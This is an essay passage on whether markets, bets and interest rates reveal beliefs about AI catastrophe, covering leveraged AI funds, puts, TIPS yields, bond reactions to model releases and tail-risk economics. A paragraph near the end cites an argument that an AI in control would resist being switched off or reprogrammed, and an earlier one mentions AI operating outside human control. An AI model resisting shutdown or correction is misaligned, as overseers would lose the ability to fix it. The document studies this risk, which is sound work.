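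Investors' returns for the year depended on when they joined. The fund had gained 439% in the first half. Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that it then lost 65% after fees in the third quarter and was still up 88.5% for the year to September. By the end of September, $100 invested at the start of January was worth about $189, while $100 invested at the start of July was worth $35. Aschenbrenner had suggested in a letter on 24 July that it was a good time to add money.

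In *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, Brown (2026) explains why borrowing can ruin even an investor who is right. Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, very generously assumes that a portfolio of AI shares earns 40% a year more than cash, with volatility of 50%. In 1956 John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, published a rule for how much to bet to grow fastest over the long run. Here it gives 0.40 ÷ 0.50² = 1.6, so the fund should hold $1.60 of shares for every dollar of its own.

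The typical growth rate, relative to cash, is roughly:

leverage × extra return − ½ × leverage² × volatility²

At 1.6 times leverage, this is 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32 a year, or about 17% in six months. At 3.2 times, it is zero. *本轮牛市“最大神话”落幕*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, put the fund's leverage at about four times, which gives 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4. A typical fund with that leverage would shrink by about a third each year, even if its shares were excellent investments. A few very lucky funds would make enormous gains, and Brown thinks a return of 439% in half a year should have been a sign of such luck.

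Aschenbrenner may still be right about AI. In November he told investors to expect "full-on superintelligence in 2028", meaning AI far more capable than people. But his fund could not hold its shares through one bad month. Short sellers face the same danger, because they must provide more cash whenever the price rises. The fund has since stopped borrowing and suspended short selling. It kept a stake of about $5 billion in Anthropic. Those shares do not trade publicly, and no lender could force the fund to sell them.

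The case therefore supports Cowen's choice of puts over short sales, because people who pay for their puts in full never have to find more cash. They can still run out of patience. Brown and the investor Richard Dewey studied the people who bet against American subprime mortgages between 2005 and 2008 and found that predicting the crash was the easy part. These investors paid to keep their bets open for years and depended on banks that might fail in the crash they expected. Michael Burry, the best known of them, almost lost control of his positions when his investors revolted.

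Buyers of puts also need a working market to collect. When the First World War began in 1914, the New York Stock Exchange closed for more than four months. An AI disaster bad enough to make the puts valuable could also delay payment until the money was much less useful.

### Bets that pay if people survive

A believer and a sceptic can bet with each other directly if the sceptic pays first, because the believer can then use the money before any catastrophe. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

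The terms are weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than they seem. Doubling in 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation, which is less than most credit cards charge, so someone who thought AI was harmless could have accepted the money as a reasonable loan. Such a bet also benefits the believer only if he spends the money rather than setting aside enough to be sure of repaying it. A sceptic who offered much larger sums would have to trust that someone who expects the world to end will be able to repay.

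People could also bet on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres or an agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI. They would then win money in cases where they expect to be alive to spend it.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a moratorium becomes law before 2030, and a believer gives it a 20% chance. This person expects to survive with 90% probability if it passes and 50% if it does not. The highest price worth paying, P, is the one at which the possible gain and the possible loss, each counted only if the believer survives, are equal:

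0.2 × 0.9 × (1 − P) = 0.8 × 0.5 × P

This gives P ≈ $0.31, so the believer should be willing to pay up to 31 cents for a contract that they think has only a one-in-five chance of paying out.

This trade is a clever way to profit from a belief about extinction, but outsiders would find it hard to interpret. Someone with no fear of AI who thought a moratorium was 31% likely would pay the same price. If many believers traded like this, they would also push the price above the moratorium's real chance of passing, making the market a worse forecast. The money bet couldn't be spent on campaigning, and anyone who bet against the moratorium would have a reason to oppose it.

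Bets on smaller harms are easier to interpret. Two people could bet on whether AI will cause an agreed number of deaths, or whether an AI system will operate outside human control by 2030, and both would expect to be alive to settle the bet. These bets test forecasts of warning signs, so someone who predicts extinction could lose one and still be right about extinction.

### What a portfolio reveals

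In his August post, Cowen wrote that short positions "reveal your true soul". He suggested that worried people do not buy puts because, deep down, they realise that AI will not be so bad.

The larger the share of sincere people who would buy puts, the more strongly a lack of puts suggests insincerity. Suppose that someone is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that 5% of insincere people hold puts anyway. If 90% of sincere people would hold them, then learning that this person has none lowers the chance of sincerity from 50% to about 10%. If only 20% would, it falls to about 46%. The 20% figure seems more realistic, since most people never trade options, whatever they expect the economy to do, and many of those who fear AI have good reasons not to start. Cowen writes as if 90% were closer to the truth. He also says that few if any worried people hold such puts, but he cites no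 survey.

Buying puts would not be clear proof of fear either, because someone who thinks AI is an overpriced fad would buy the same ones as someone who thinks it will cause a disaster. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) goes through a quarterly filing that the fund founded by Aschenbrenner, one of AI's most famous believers, made to the American regulator in May. The filing listed puts covering shares worth $8.46 billion in almost every major AI chip company, though the puts themselves would have cost far less. Such filings also leave out short sales and some other contracts, so nobody could work out the fund's overall position from this one, or its founder's view of extinction.

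A portfolio is better evidence about narrower beliefs. Someone who borrows heavily to buy AI shares almost certainly expects AI companies to do well soon. Someone who predicts a visible AI disaster within two years and owns only shares either has not thought about hedging or is less confident than they sound. But people who think AI will bring either a boom or sudden extinction have no reason to own anything unusual.

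Even if Cowen could prove that every worried person was insincere, he would learn very little about AI. Similarly, cigarettes are just as dangerous even though doctors who smoke may not fully believe their own warnings.

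## What share prices and interest rates reveal about catastrophic risk

One worried person's portfolio is weak evidence about AI. Market prices could be better, because they combine the trades of millions of people who lose money when they are wrong. Cowen relies on this when he asks whether any price reflects a serious chance of disaster. But a steady price is reassuring only if investors' fear would have moved it noticeably. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the size of that movement.

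### What a yearly risk of ruin does to a share price

A share is worth the dividends it will pay in future, with later dividends counting for less because investors want a return for waiting. If dividends grow at a steady rate for ever, the sum simplifies to:

price = next year's dividend ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require. Suppose they require 7%, and a share will pay $4 next year and 3% more each year after that. The share's price is next year's payment divided by the gap between the two rates, or $4 ÷ (0.07 − 0.03) = $100.

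Now suppose investors also see a 1% chance each year that the share becomes worthless. This is a hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. It makes distant dividends less likely to arrive than near ones, and the effect on the price is almost the same as adding the hazard rate to the discount rate:

price = next year's dividend ÷ (discount rate + hazard rate − growth rate)

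| Yearly hazard of total loss | Expected growth | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | $100.00 |
| 0.1% | 3% | $97.60 |
| 1% | 3% | $80.00 |
| 1% | 4% | $100.00 |

A 1% annual hazard means a chance of catastrophe of about 40% over 50 years. If investors suddenly came to believe in it, share prices would fall by 20%, which would be easy to notice. A 0.1% hazard still means a 5% chance over 50 years, but it would lower prices by only 2.4%. American shares often move that much in a week or two for other reasons.

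Optimism about profits can also mask the effect of catastrophic risk on share prices. In the last row of the table, one extra percentage point of expected growth cancels the effect of a 1% yearly risk of ruin. A temporary risk also lowers prices less than a permanent one. A 1% yearly risk that lasted ten years and then disappeared would lower the price by about 8%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, add several reasons not to infer forecasts about AI from share prices. A company might build extremely powerful AI but earn little from it, because a government took over the company or because the company had promised to give away its largest profits. The company might also be private, so its value would not appear in any share index.

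### The interest-rate argument

These three economists recommend watching long-term real interest rates instead. A real interest rate is an interest rate minus inflation. The US government sells bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield, the yearly return to a buyer who holds the bond until it is repaid, is therefore a fairly direct measure of the real rate.

The argument starts from a standard equation in economics, the Ramsey rule:

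r = ρ + σg

- r is the real interest rate over some period.
- ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future. It includes both impatience and the chance that they will be dead.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services.
- σ (sigma) measures how much people dislike being poor at one time and rich at another.

If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and people expect growth of 2% a year, the real rate is 1% + 2% = 3%. If they expect AI to raise growth to 30%, the real rate is 31%. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so lenders can charge much more.

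The risk of extinction raises the real interest rate through ρ. A 3% yearly chance that everyone dies adds about three points to the rate, because savings are worth nothing if everyone is dead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted an earlier version of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, in which they imagine someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year. This person could borrow $10, promise to repay $20, and expect to repay $10 on average, so they would expect to gain by borrowing at any interest rate below 100%.

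On this argument, interest rates should be high if investors expect AI to bring either great wealth or extinction, so low rates are a sign that they expect neither. To estimate how high, the economists put Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecasts into a model. In the model, AI has some chance each year of becoming "transformative", meaning that it changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. If it does, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that economic growth jumps to 30% a year.

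| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

At the end of 2022 the 30-year real interest rate was 1.6%. The model predicts 2.8% even with no prospect of transformative AI, so its predicted rates are too high, but the economists think the differences between them are informative. They concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" the idea of transformative AI within ten years and did not consider it very likely within 30 to 50. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could make a great deal of money.

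Interest rates provide a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, but very little information about whether it will be dangerous. When economists raised the assumed chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

The same equation makes share prices even harder to interpret. If σ is 2 rather than 1, an extra point of expected growth adds two points to the interest rate. If the discount rate on the $100 share rises by as much, the gap between the discount rate and growth widens from 4 points to 5, and the price falls to $80. Faster expected growth then lowers the price as much as a 1% yearly risk of ruin would.

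### The historical evidence

Chow and colleagues compared real rates with later growth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, using about 25 to 40 years of data from inflation-linked bonds. Higher real rates tended to precede 10 to 20 years of faster growth. But the periods overlap heavily and the four economies often rise and fall together, so there are far fewer independent cases than data points.

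They also used professional forecasts from up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their estimate of long-run growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. Revised growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. These results support the direction of the effect, but growth in these data changed by only a point or two, never by close to 28.

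There is much less evidence on extinction. The economists found almost no research on whether fear of human extinction raises interest rates, so they relied on studies of people who learned how long they were likely to live. After a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies are good evidence that people invest less in a future they do not expect to see. But one person's shorter life does not affect the world's interest rates, and most of those people could still leave their savings to someone.

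Cold War surveys about nuclear war would be a closer comparison, but their reported findings conflict. The forum post reports that people who feared war saved less, while the 2023 paper reports that a 1990 survey found they saved more. The economists call this evidence tentative.

### Saving for a disaster

Fear can also push interest rates down. People who are unsure whether AI will make them rich or take their jobs may save more in case things go badly, which economists call precautionary saving. The 2023 paper includes it by subtracting a term from the equation:

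r = ρ + σg − ½σ²v

Here v is the variance of growth, the square of its standard deviation. Suppose ρ is 1%, σ is 2, and people expect growth of 2% with a standard deviation of 2%. The real rate is then about 4.9%. If AI raises expected growth to 3% and the standard deviation to 12%, the rate falls to about 4.1%, even though people expect to be richer.

The effect is strongest for a catastrophe that most people survive. With σ equal to 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, so investors would highly value a safe bond that still pays after such a collapse. In this model, a 1% yearly chance of a collapse that halves everyone's consumption lowers the real rate by about three points, while a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it by about one. If investors believed there was a 1% yearly chance of extinction and a one in 300 yearly chance of such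 a collapse, the two effects would roughly cancel out.

A low real interest rate could mean that investors see no danger, or that they are afraid and want something safe to hold. This is a serious problem for using interest rates as an indicator of catastrophe, because many AI scenarios include both extinction and disasters that some people would survive. For example, a war fought with AI weapons might ruin the world economy without killing everyone.

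The effect of growth also depends on who gets the money. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the results of a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which AI automates most human work. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, and the interest rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. Maresca's model allows people to differ from one another. If most of the gains go to people who own shares, those who rely on wages may become poorer and want to save. Chow and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this objection that the wealthy own most of the assets and so have most influence on interest rates, and that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit nearly everyone. The second reply seems weaker to me than the first—

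a country's output can grow very fast while many of its wage earners lose ground.

Growth can also change what people want to buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues discuss a related difficulty. If AI creates new goods people badly want, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, money will be just as useful to them when they are rich, so they will still have a reason to save. Chow and colleagues note that even then, rates would rise if extinction were likely.

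### Would bond traders correct the mistake?

Interest rates reflect a forecast only if bond traders have made one. Pension funds and life insurers buy long-term bonds to match payments they have promised, whatever they think of AI. Many other traders care mainly about what inflation and the central bank will do in the coming months.

A few well-informed traders can sometimes correct a price. Someone who thought real rates were too low could short long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. Chow and colleagues calculate that a fund of very long inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% if rates rose by three percentage points. Yudkowsky's objection to betting on extinction applies here too, and Chow and colleagues accept that the trade would fail if an AI took over without warning. But they think people should be very confident in that scenario before using it as an excuse not to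 trade.

They also suggest borrowing money now and spending it, for example on AI safety research. This makes sense for a believer even if the market never corrects itself. But it does little to correct the market, because privately held US government debt alone was worth about $17 trillion when they wrote, and no bank will lend a few thousand worried people enough to affect its price.

If AI brings rapid growth and leaves people alive, the usual corrections should work much better. Bond prices are therefore better evidence about an AI boom than about sudden extinction.

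### Real rates in late 2026

Real interest rates have risen a long way since the economists first made their argument. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Just over a year earlier, the US government had sold 10-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 1.843% (Tipswatch, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*, 2025). In August 2026 it sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at 2.973%, the highest real yield since it resumed issuing them in 2010.

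The 30-year rate has thus risen by almost 1.4 points since the end of 2022. In the model that Chow and colleagues used, this corresponds to a somewhat more than 20% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2043. Rates rise for many other reasons, so that figure is not a literal forecast. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes this year's increase mostly to an inflation shock. When real rates rose by about two points during 2022, Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and the central bank's response were much more plausible causes than AI.

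AI can also affect interest rates today, even if no one is forecasting the distant future. Horwich (2026) explains in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that companies' huge investments in data centres push rates up, although weaker investment in housing has offset this so far. People whose shares have risen are also spending more.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tried to separate some of these causes. They studied the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, which has risen by about one point since 2020. Its movements in the three days around each of 52 pieces of news about taxes, spending and government debt added up to about a fifth of the rise. Movements around AI releases and central bank meetings went in the opposite direction. Christensen and Rudebusch call the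 rise a puzzle. Their data end in September 2025, before the further increase in 2026.

A modest change in investors' fear would be very hard to detect amid this much unexplained movement. The yield on ordinary 30-year government bonds ranged from 4.632% in February 2026 to 5.664% in October, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). That is about one percentage point in eight months, nearly as much as the model adds for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

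A clear rise in real interest rates caused by AI would not settle the dispute between Cowen and his critics. Cowen has predicted that AI will push real rates up "for a considerable period of time", because he expects a boom, but people who fear extinction also predict a rise. Cowen also has what he calls his Third Law, that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong".

### Bond yields around AI releases

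Economists can reduce the noise by looking only at the days around important AI news. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) did this for major model releases in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* Their original sample had 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024. In July 2026 they extended it to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, covering models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

Yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds fell after a release and stayed lower for about six weeks. The average decline was more than a tenth of a percentage point for some long-term bonds. Under the simple theory, yields should have risen if investors had become more confident of an AI boom or more afraid of extinction.

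To test whether this result could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. If releases had no effect, a result this strong would be expected about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, after adjusting for the number of bonds they tested. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%. The shorter window gives reasonable evidence of a real effect, and the longer one gives much less.

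They then used Metaculus, a forecasting website, to sort the releases by whether forecasters' expected date for general AI moved closer (17 releases) or further away (13 releases) around the time of the release. The fall in yields came mainly around the 17 releases that made AI seem to be advancing faster. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved consistently around either group.

Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model where everyone shares the same prospects to interpret the fall. In that model, each release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in probability adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with at least a 2.9% yearly chance of extinction or abundance. That is hard to reconcile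 with a 30-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022.

A change in the fear of extinction cannot fully explain the changes in bond prices, though it could be part of the explanation. If only that fear had changed, ordinary and inflation-linked bonds that mature on the same date would have changed in price by the same proportion, since both become worthless if everyone is dead. But at long maturities, the ordinary bonds gained more.

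Other economists have offered explanations for how yields could fall even as investors become more optimistic. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save much of what they receive, or they may make the government's debt safer. Lustig, Kung and Paron point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt. That would explain falling yields, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default, which should have fallen if the debt had become safer.

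The same finding has therefore been interpreted in opposite ways. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the paper's question with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors do take the possibility seriously, because bonds with no direct connection to AI respond to AI news. Their conclusion is more careful because it depends on yields having moved, not on a disputed explanation for the direction.

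Later studies partly confirm the result. Christensen and Rudebusch used 26 release dates up to September 2025 and a window of only three days, which limits the effect of unrelated news. Their four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around the releases. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, whose weights anyone can download. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the 24 closed releases, rose by about as much around the 23 open ones, and hardly changed when he combined the two groups. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasters' dates closer and those that pushed them back.

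Björkegren's result is hard to explain by AI progress in general, because open and closed models use similar technology. Investors may think that open models spread the profits more widely, or the release dates may coincide with other news. The studies also examine mostly the same closed-model releases, so they are not independent tests, and none includes a model released in 2026. They give some reason to think that bond investors notice AI, but they do not show how likely those investors think a catastrophe is.

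### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026, a fictional account of the next few years appeared to move share prices. It was published by Citrini Research, which writes about investments, and it imagines AI agents replacing office workers. At first profits soar, and the S&P 500 approaches 8,000 by October 2026. But the people who have lost their jobs stop spending, and the account describes "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national statistics without reaching ordinary households. Citrini called the account a scenario, not a forecast.

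Shares in software companies were falling at the time, to about a third below their recent peak. IBM's fell 13% on 23 February. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* describes the Citrini post as one catalyst for the sell-off. New AI tools such as Claude Code, which writes software, had also made investors nervous. The panic did not show in the S&P 500, which was almost exactly where it had ended 2025.

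The Clark Center, which regularly surveys economists, asked its finance panel whether an AI-driven boom in the productivity of services within five years would substantially reduce the value of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by the experts' confidence, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed and 29% disagreed. Anil Kashyap, a member of the panel, thought the scenario assumed that large organisations could change far more quickly than they really can.

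The post alone probably did not justify the fall in IBM's shares. Suppose the scenario would halve the company's value. A 13% fall would then be reasonable only if investors had raised the scenario's probability by 26 percentage points in a day, after reading a story that contained no new facts about IBM. More likely, the vivid story prompted investors to act on worries they already had, or they sold because they expected others to sell.

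The episode complicates Cowen's request for market evidence. He wants to use prices to check frightening stories, but prices are much less useful for this if the stories can move them. Someone who published a scenario, watched shares fall and then cited the fall as confirmation would be treating a reaction to the scenario as independent evidence for it. A forecaster who predicted the fall might also have understood investors rather than AI.

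It also suggests which scenarios are likely to affect prices. Citrini described losses to particular kinds of company within about two years, so a reader could sell those companies' shares and buy others. A scenario in which everyone dies gives an investor no reason to prefer one company to another.

### Shares in AI developers

For a long time, investors who wanted to bet on the leading AI developers had to buy shares in their suppliers or in much larger technology companies. Anthropic's move to list its shares in November 2026 makes a more direct bet possible. The listing also means the company has to describe its main risks to potential investors, as American law requires of any company that sells shares to the public.

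The description of risks in a company's filing is meant to help people decide whether to buy its shares. It covers harm to others mainly when that harm could cost the company money, such as through lawsuits, new regulations or lost customers. Companies also have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because investors find it harder to sue over a loss if the company warned them about it. A warning of catastrophe in an AI developer's filing is therefore only weak evidence that its managers expect one.

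An AI developer's share price leaves out most of the harm the company might cause, because limited liability means shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $100 billion. Even if courts took everything the company owned, its shareholders would lose only $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $10 billion, or 1% of the company's value.

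This can make a dangerous decision look like good news. Suppose the company could remove the risk by delaying a product, which would cost it $20 billion in profit. If it releases the product on schedule, shareholders gain $20 billion and take on an expected loss of $10 billion, so the share price should rise. For society as a whole, the gain is $20 billion and the expected loss is $100 billion.

In practice shareholders might lose even less, because victims would have to prove that the company was legally responsible. Investors who own shares in many companies would suffer more of the damage, since a disaster on that scale would hurt other businesses too. But that additional loss would lower the other companies' share prices, not the developer's.

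## Why rare extreme losses can outweigh common ones

Like share prices, yearly totals of past losses can leave out a danger's worst possible outcomes. For example, AI-related crime and accidents might cost one country exactly 0.5% of GDP every year. In another country, they might cost nothing in most years, but with a 1% chance each year of a disaster that wipes out half of that year's GDP. Both countries have the same expected yearly loss, because 0.01 × 50% = 0.5%.

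Averaging ten years of losses gives the right answer in the first country, but no ten-year record can give it in the second. There, the chance of ten years without a disaster is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the average loss will most likely be zero. If one disaster strikes, the average is 5% of GDP a year, which is ten times too high.

The second country is also worse off, because people mind losing half their income more than 100 times as much as losing 0.5% of it. If σ, which measures this aversion in the Ramsey rule, is 2, they mind it about 200 times as much. The rare disaster is then about twice as bad as the steady loss, although the expected loss of income is the same.

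### Fat tails

The average loss can depend heavily on the very largest losses. Average human height does not depend on extremes in this way, since height roughly follows a normal distribution, in which only 0.13% of cases lie more than three standard deviations above the average (Conte and Kelly, 2021). But according to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, the 2011 earthquake in Japan was six times larger than the most powerful one previously measured there. If earthquakes were distributed like heights, it would have been the equivalent of a woman 20 feet tall.

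The standard example of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. Suppose yearly losses are always at least $1 billion, and the chance that they exceed x billion is:

P(loss > x) = 1 ÷ x^1.1

The exponent, 1.1, determines how quickly large losses become rare. The median annual loss is about $1.9 billion. The mean is 1.1 ÷ (1.1 − 1) = 11, or $11 billion, and losses are below the mean in about 93% of years.

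| Yearly loss above | Share of years | Share of all losses in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| $1.9 billion | 50% | 94% |
| $11 billion | 7% | 79% |
| $100 billion | 0.6% | 63% |
| $1 trillion | 0.05% | 50% |

Half of the expected loss comes from extreme years that occur once in 2,000 years. A century of perfect records would have a 95% chance of containing no such year. An average taken over five years would fall below the true mean about nine times in ten, and the people who calculated it would have no sign that it was too low.

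A longer record of ordinary years does little to fix this. If the exponent were 1.05 instead of 1.1, the mean would almost double, to $21 billion, while the median would rise only from $1.88 billion to $1.94 billion. At an exponent of 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Two forecasters could therefore agree about almost every year on record and still disagree greatly about the expected loss.

Nobody knows whether AI losses have a tail this fat, and 1.1 is an extreme choice. But a thinner tail can still matter a lot. The economist John Quiggin estimates that around half or more of the expected harm from climate change comes from outcomes that climate scientists call "extremely unlikely" (a chance of 5% or less) (*Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, 2018).

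### Losses that nobody can recover from

Averages also treat ten losses of $100 billion as equal to one loss of $1 trillion. That is reasonable if people can recover from both. Hugging Face rebuilt its machines within weeks, and countries have recovered from much worse. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) found that output per person fell by more than half in 1.1% of overlapping ten-year periods across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Wars and turmoil in commodity prices caused many of the worst collapses. But people in those countries could still trade with, borrow from or flee to places that had not collapsed.

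A permanent loss costs far more than a temporary one of the same size. Suppose output grows by 2% a year and people discount future output by 3% a year. Losing half of one year's output costs half a year's output. Losing half of all future output costs:

0.5 ÷ (0.03 − 0.02) = 50 years' output

Extinction is worse still because, besides ruling out recovery and compensation, it would leave nobody to learn from the mistake the way engineers learn from plane crashes. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make a similar argument about an AI takeover that people survive at first. An AI in control would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it, so its makers would have to get its goals right on the first critical try. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but they cannot be sure the lessons will carry over to one that can resist correction.

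When a dangerous step can't be undone, that is a good reason to delay it, because people can end a delay later. But delay can also cause permanent losses. If advanced AI would cure diseases, some people will die waiting for it. The economist Charles Jones has found that fairly large risks from AI can be worth taking if AI also reduces ordinary mortality.

### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that a fat tail can make ordinary cost-benefit analysis break down altogether. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, was mainly concerned with global warming, though "runaway computer systems" appear in a list of comparable dangers. His "dismal theorem" rests on three assumptions:

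- As people become poorer, an extra dollar becomes more valuable to them, without any limit as their consumption approaches zero.
- Nobody knows how widely outcomes can vary. People have to estimate this from a finite number of observations, and they begin without ruling out any value, however large.
- Nothing else that people know puts a firm upper limit on the damage.

Under these assumptions, an extra dollar in the future has infinite expected value, so people today should give up almost anything to make sure their descendants have one more dollar.

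The proof compares how fast an extra dollar gains value as consumption falls with how fast deeper collapses become less likely. With σ equal to 2, the dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. If people knew exactly how widely outcomes varied, and outcomes followed a normal distribution, the probability would fall fast enough to outweigh this rise. Because they have to estimate the variation, the distribution has a fatter tail. Suppose the probability of a collapse falls with the tenth power of the number of halvings. Three halvings are then about 58 times less likely than two, which outweighs the fourfold rise in the dollar's value. But eleven halvings are only 2.6 times less likely than ten, so the deeper collapse adds more to the dollar's expected value. Each further halving adds even more. More data would move this turning point to deeper collapses, but no finite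 amount would remove it.

Ten halvings would leave people with about a thousandth of their present consumption, and they would starve well before that. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, based on how much society values its own survival. The result is then finite but depends heavily on that value. If survival is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, people should give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If it is worth 100 times, which is roughly what economists use for an individual life, the figure is 33%. Weitzman thinks the value of a whole civilisation should be much higher than 100, but nobody has a good way of measuring it.

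### When the theorem fails

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs both a very fat tail and an unlimited aversion to zero consumption. His 2010 draft gives a simple test of the first condition. If σ is 2, each halving of consumption doubles the loss of well-being, so the expected loss stays finite if each halving also makes the collapse less than half as likely. From historical data on national collapses, Nordhaus estimated tail exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5. At an exponent of 3, each halving makes a collapse one-eighth as likely, and the expected loss would be infinite only if σ were at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find.

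Nordhaus rejects the second condition because it leads to absurd choices. Suppose people could deflect an asteroid that might hit the Earth for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10²⁰. This result can be avoided if there is a finite limit to how bad the outcome can be, or firm evidence that the damage is limited. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), the published version of the reply, concludes that extreme events need careful analysis but that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

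Nordhaus is right that the infinity depends on special assumptions. His historical data are less useful for AI, because every collapse in them left survivors and a functioning world outside. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered an earlier version of the criticism by pointing out that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function (the formula that converts consumption into well-being) in his own climate models. If that function's extreme results are unacceptable, the moderate results of those models also depend on a questionable formula.

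A milder version of the problem fits AI better. Nordhaus imagines officials who plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years and ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They then consider the worst in 1,000 years, then 10,000 years, and so on. Under the dismal theorem, the safe distance would grow without limit. In the milder case, rare earthquakes increase the distance a lot, but it eventually levels off. Extinction from AI could similarly dominate the expected loss without making it infinite.

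Nordhaus adds that a terrible outcome should not affect policy if no policy can prevent it. The case for spending money on AI safety therefore depends on both the size of the loss and how much the spending would lower the risk.

### Jones's estimate of what to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) multiplies the probability of death by the value of a life. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 to an average American. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), or roughly 5% of GDP a year when spread over 20 years. The calculation does not include any value for future generations.

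By the same figures, a 1% chance of extinction spread over ten years, or about 0.1% a year, costs each American an expected $10,000 a year, which is 12% of GDP per person. Cowen asked about cyber costs, and his figure for all American cybersecurity costs was 0.3% to 1.0% of GDP. Extinction would be the larger expected loss for anyone who puts its chance above about 1 in 12,000 a year.

Jones's full model adds estimates of what spending can achieve. The baseline has a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and safety spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. By the time the danger arrives, a typical 40-year-old will have lost ten of their remaining years, so the value of a life falls to about 120 times a year's consumption after discounting. Removing the removable half of the risk is therefore worth:

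0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 0.6 years' GDP

The best level of spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, the best level is 8.3%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, it is 5.9%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did very little to reduce it, which can be true even when people value survival highly.

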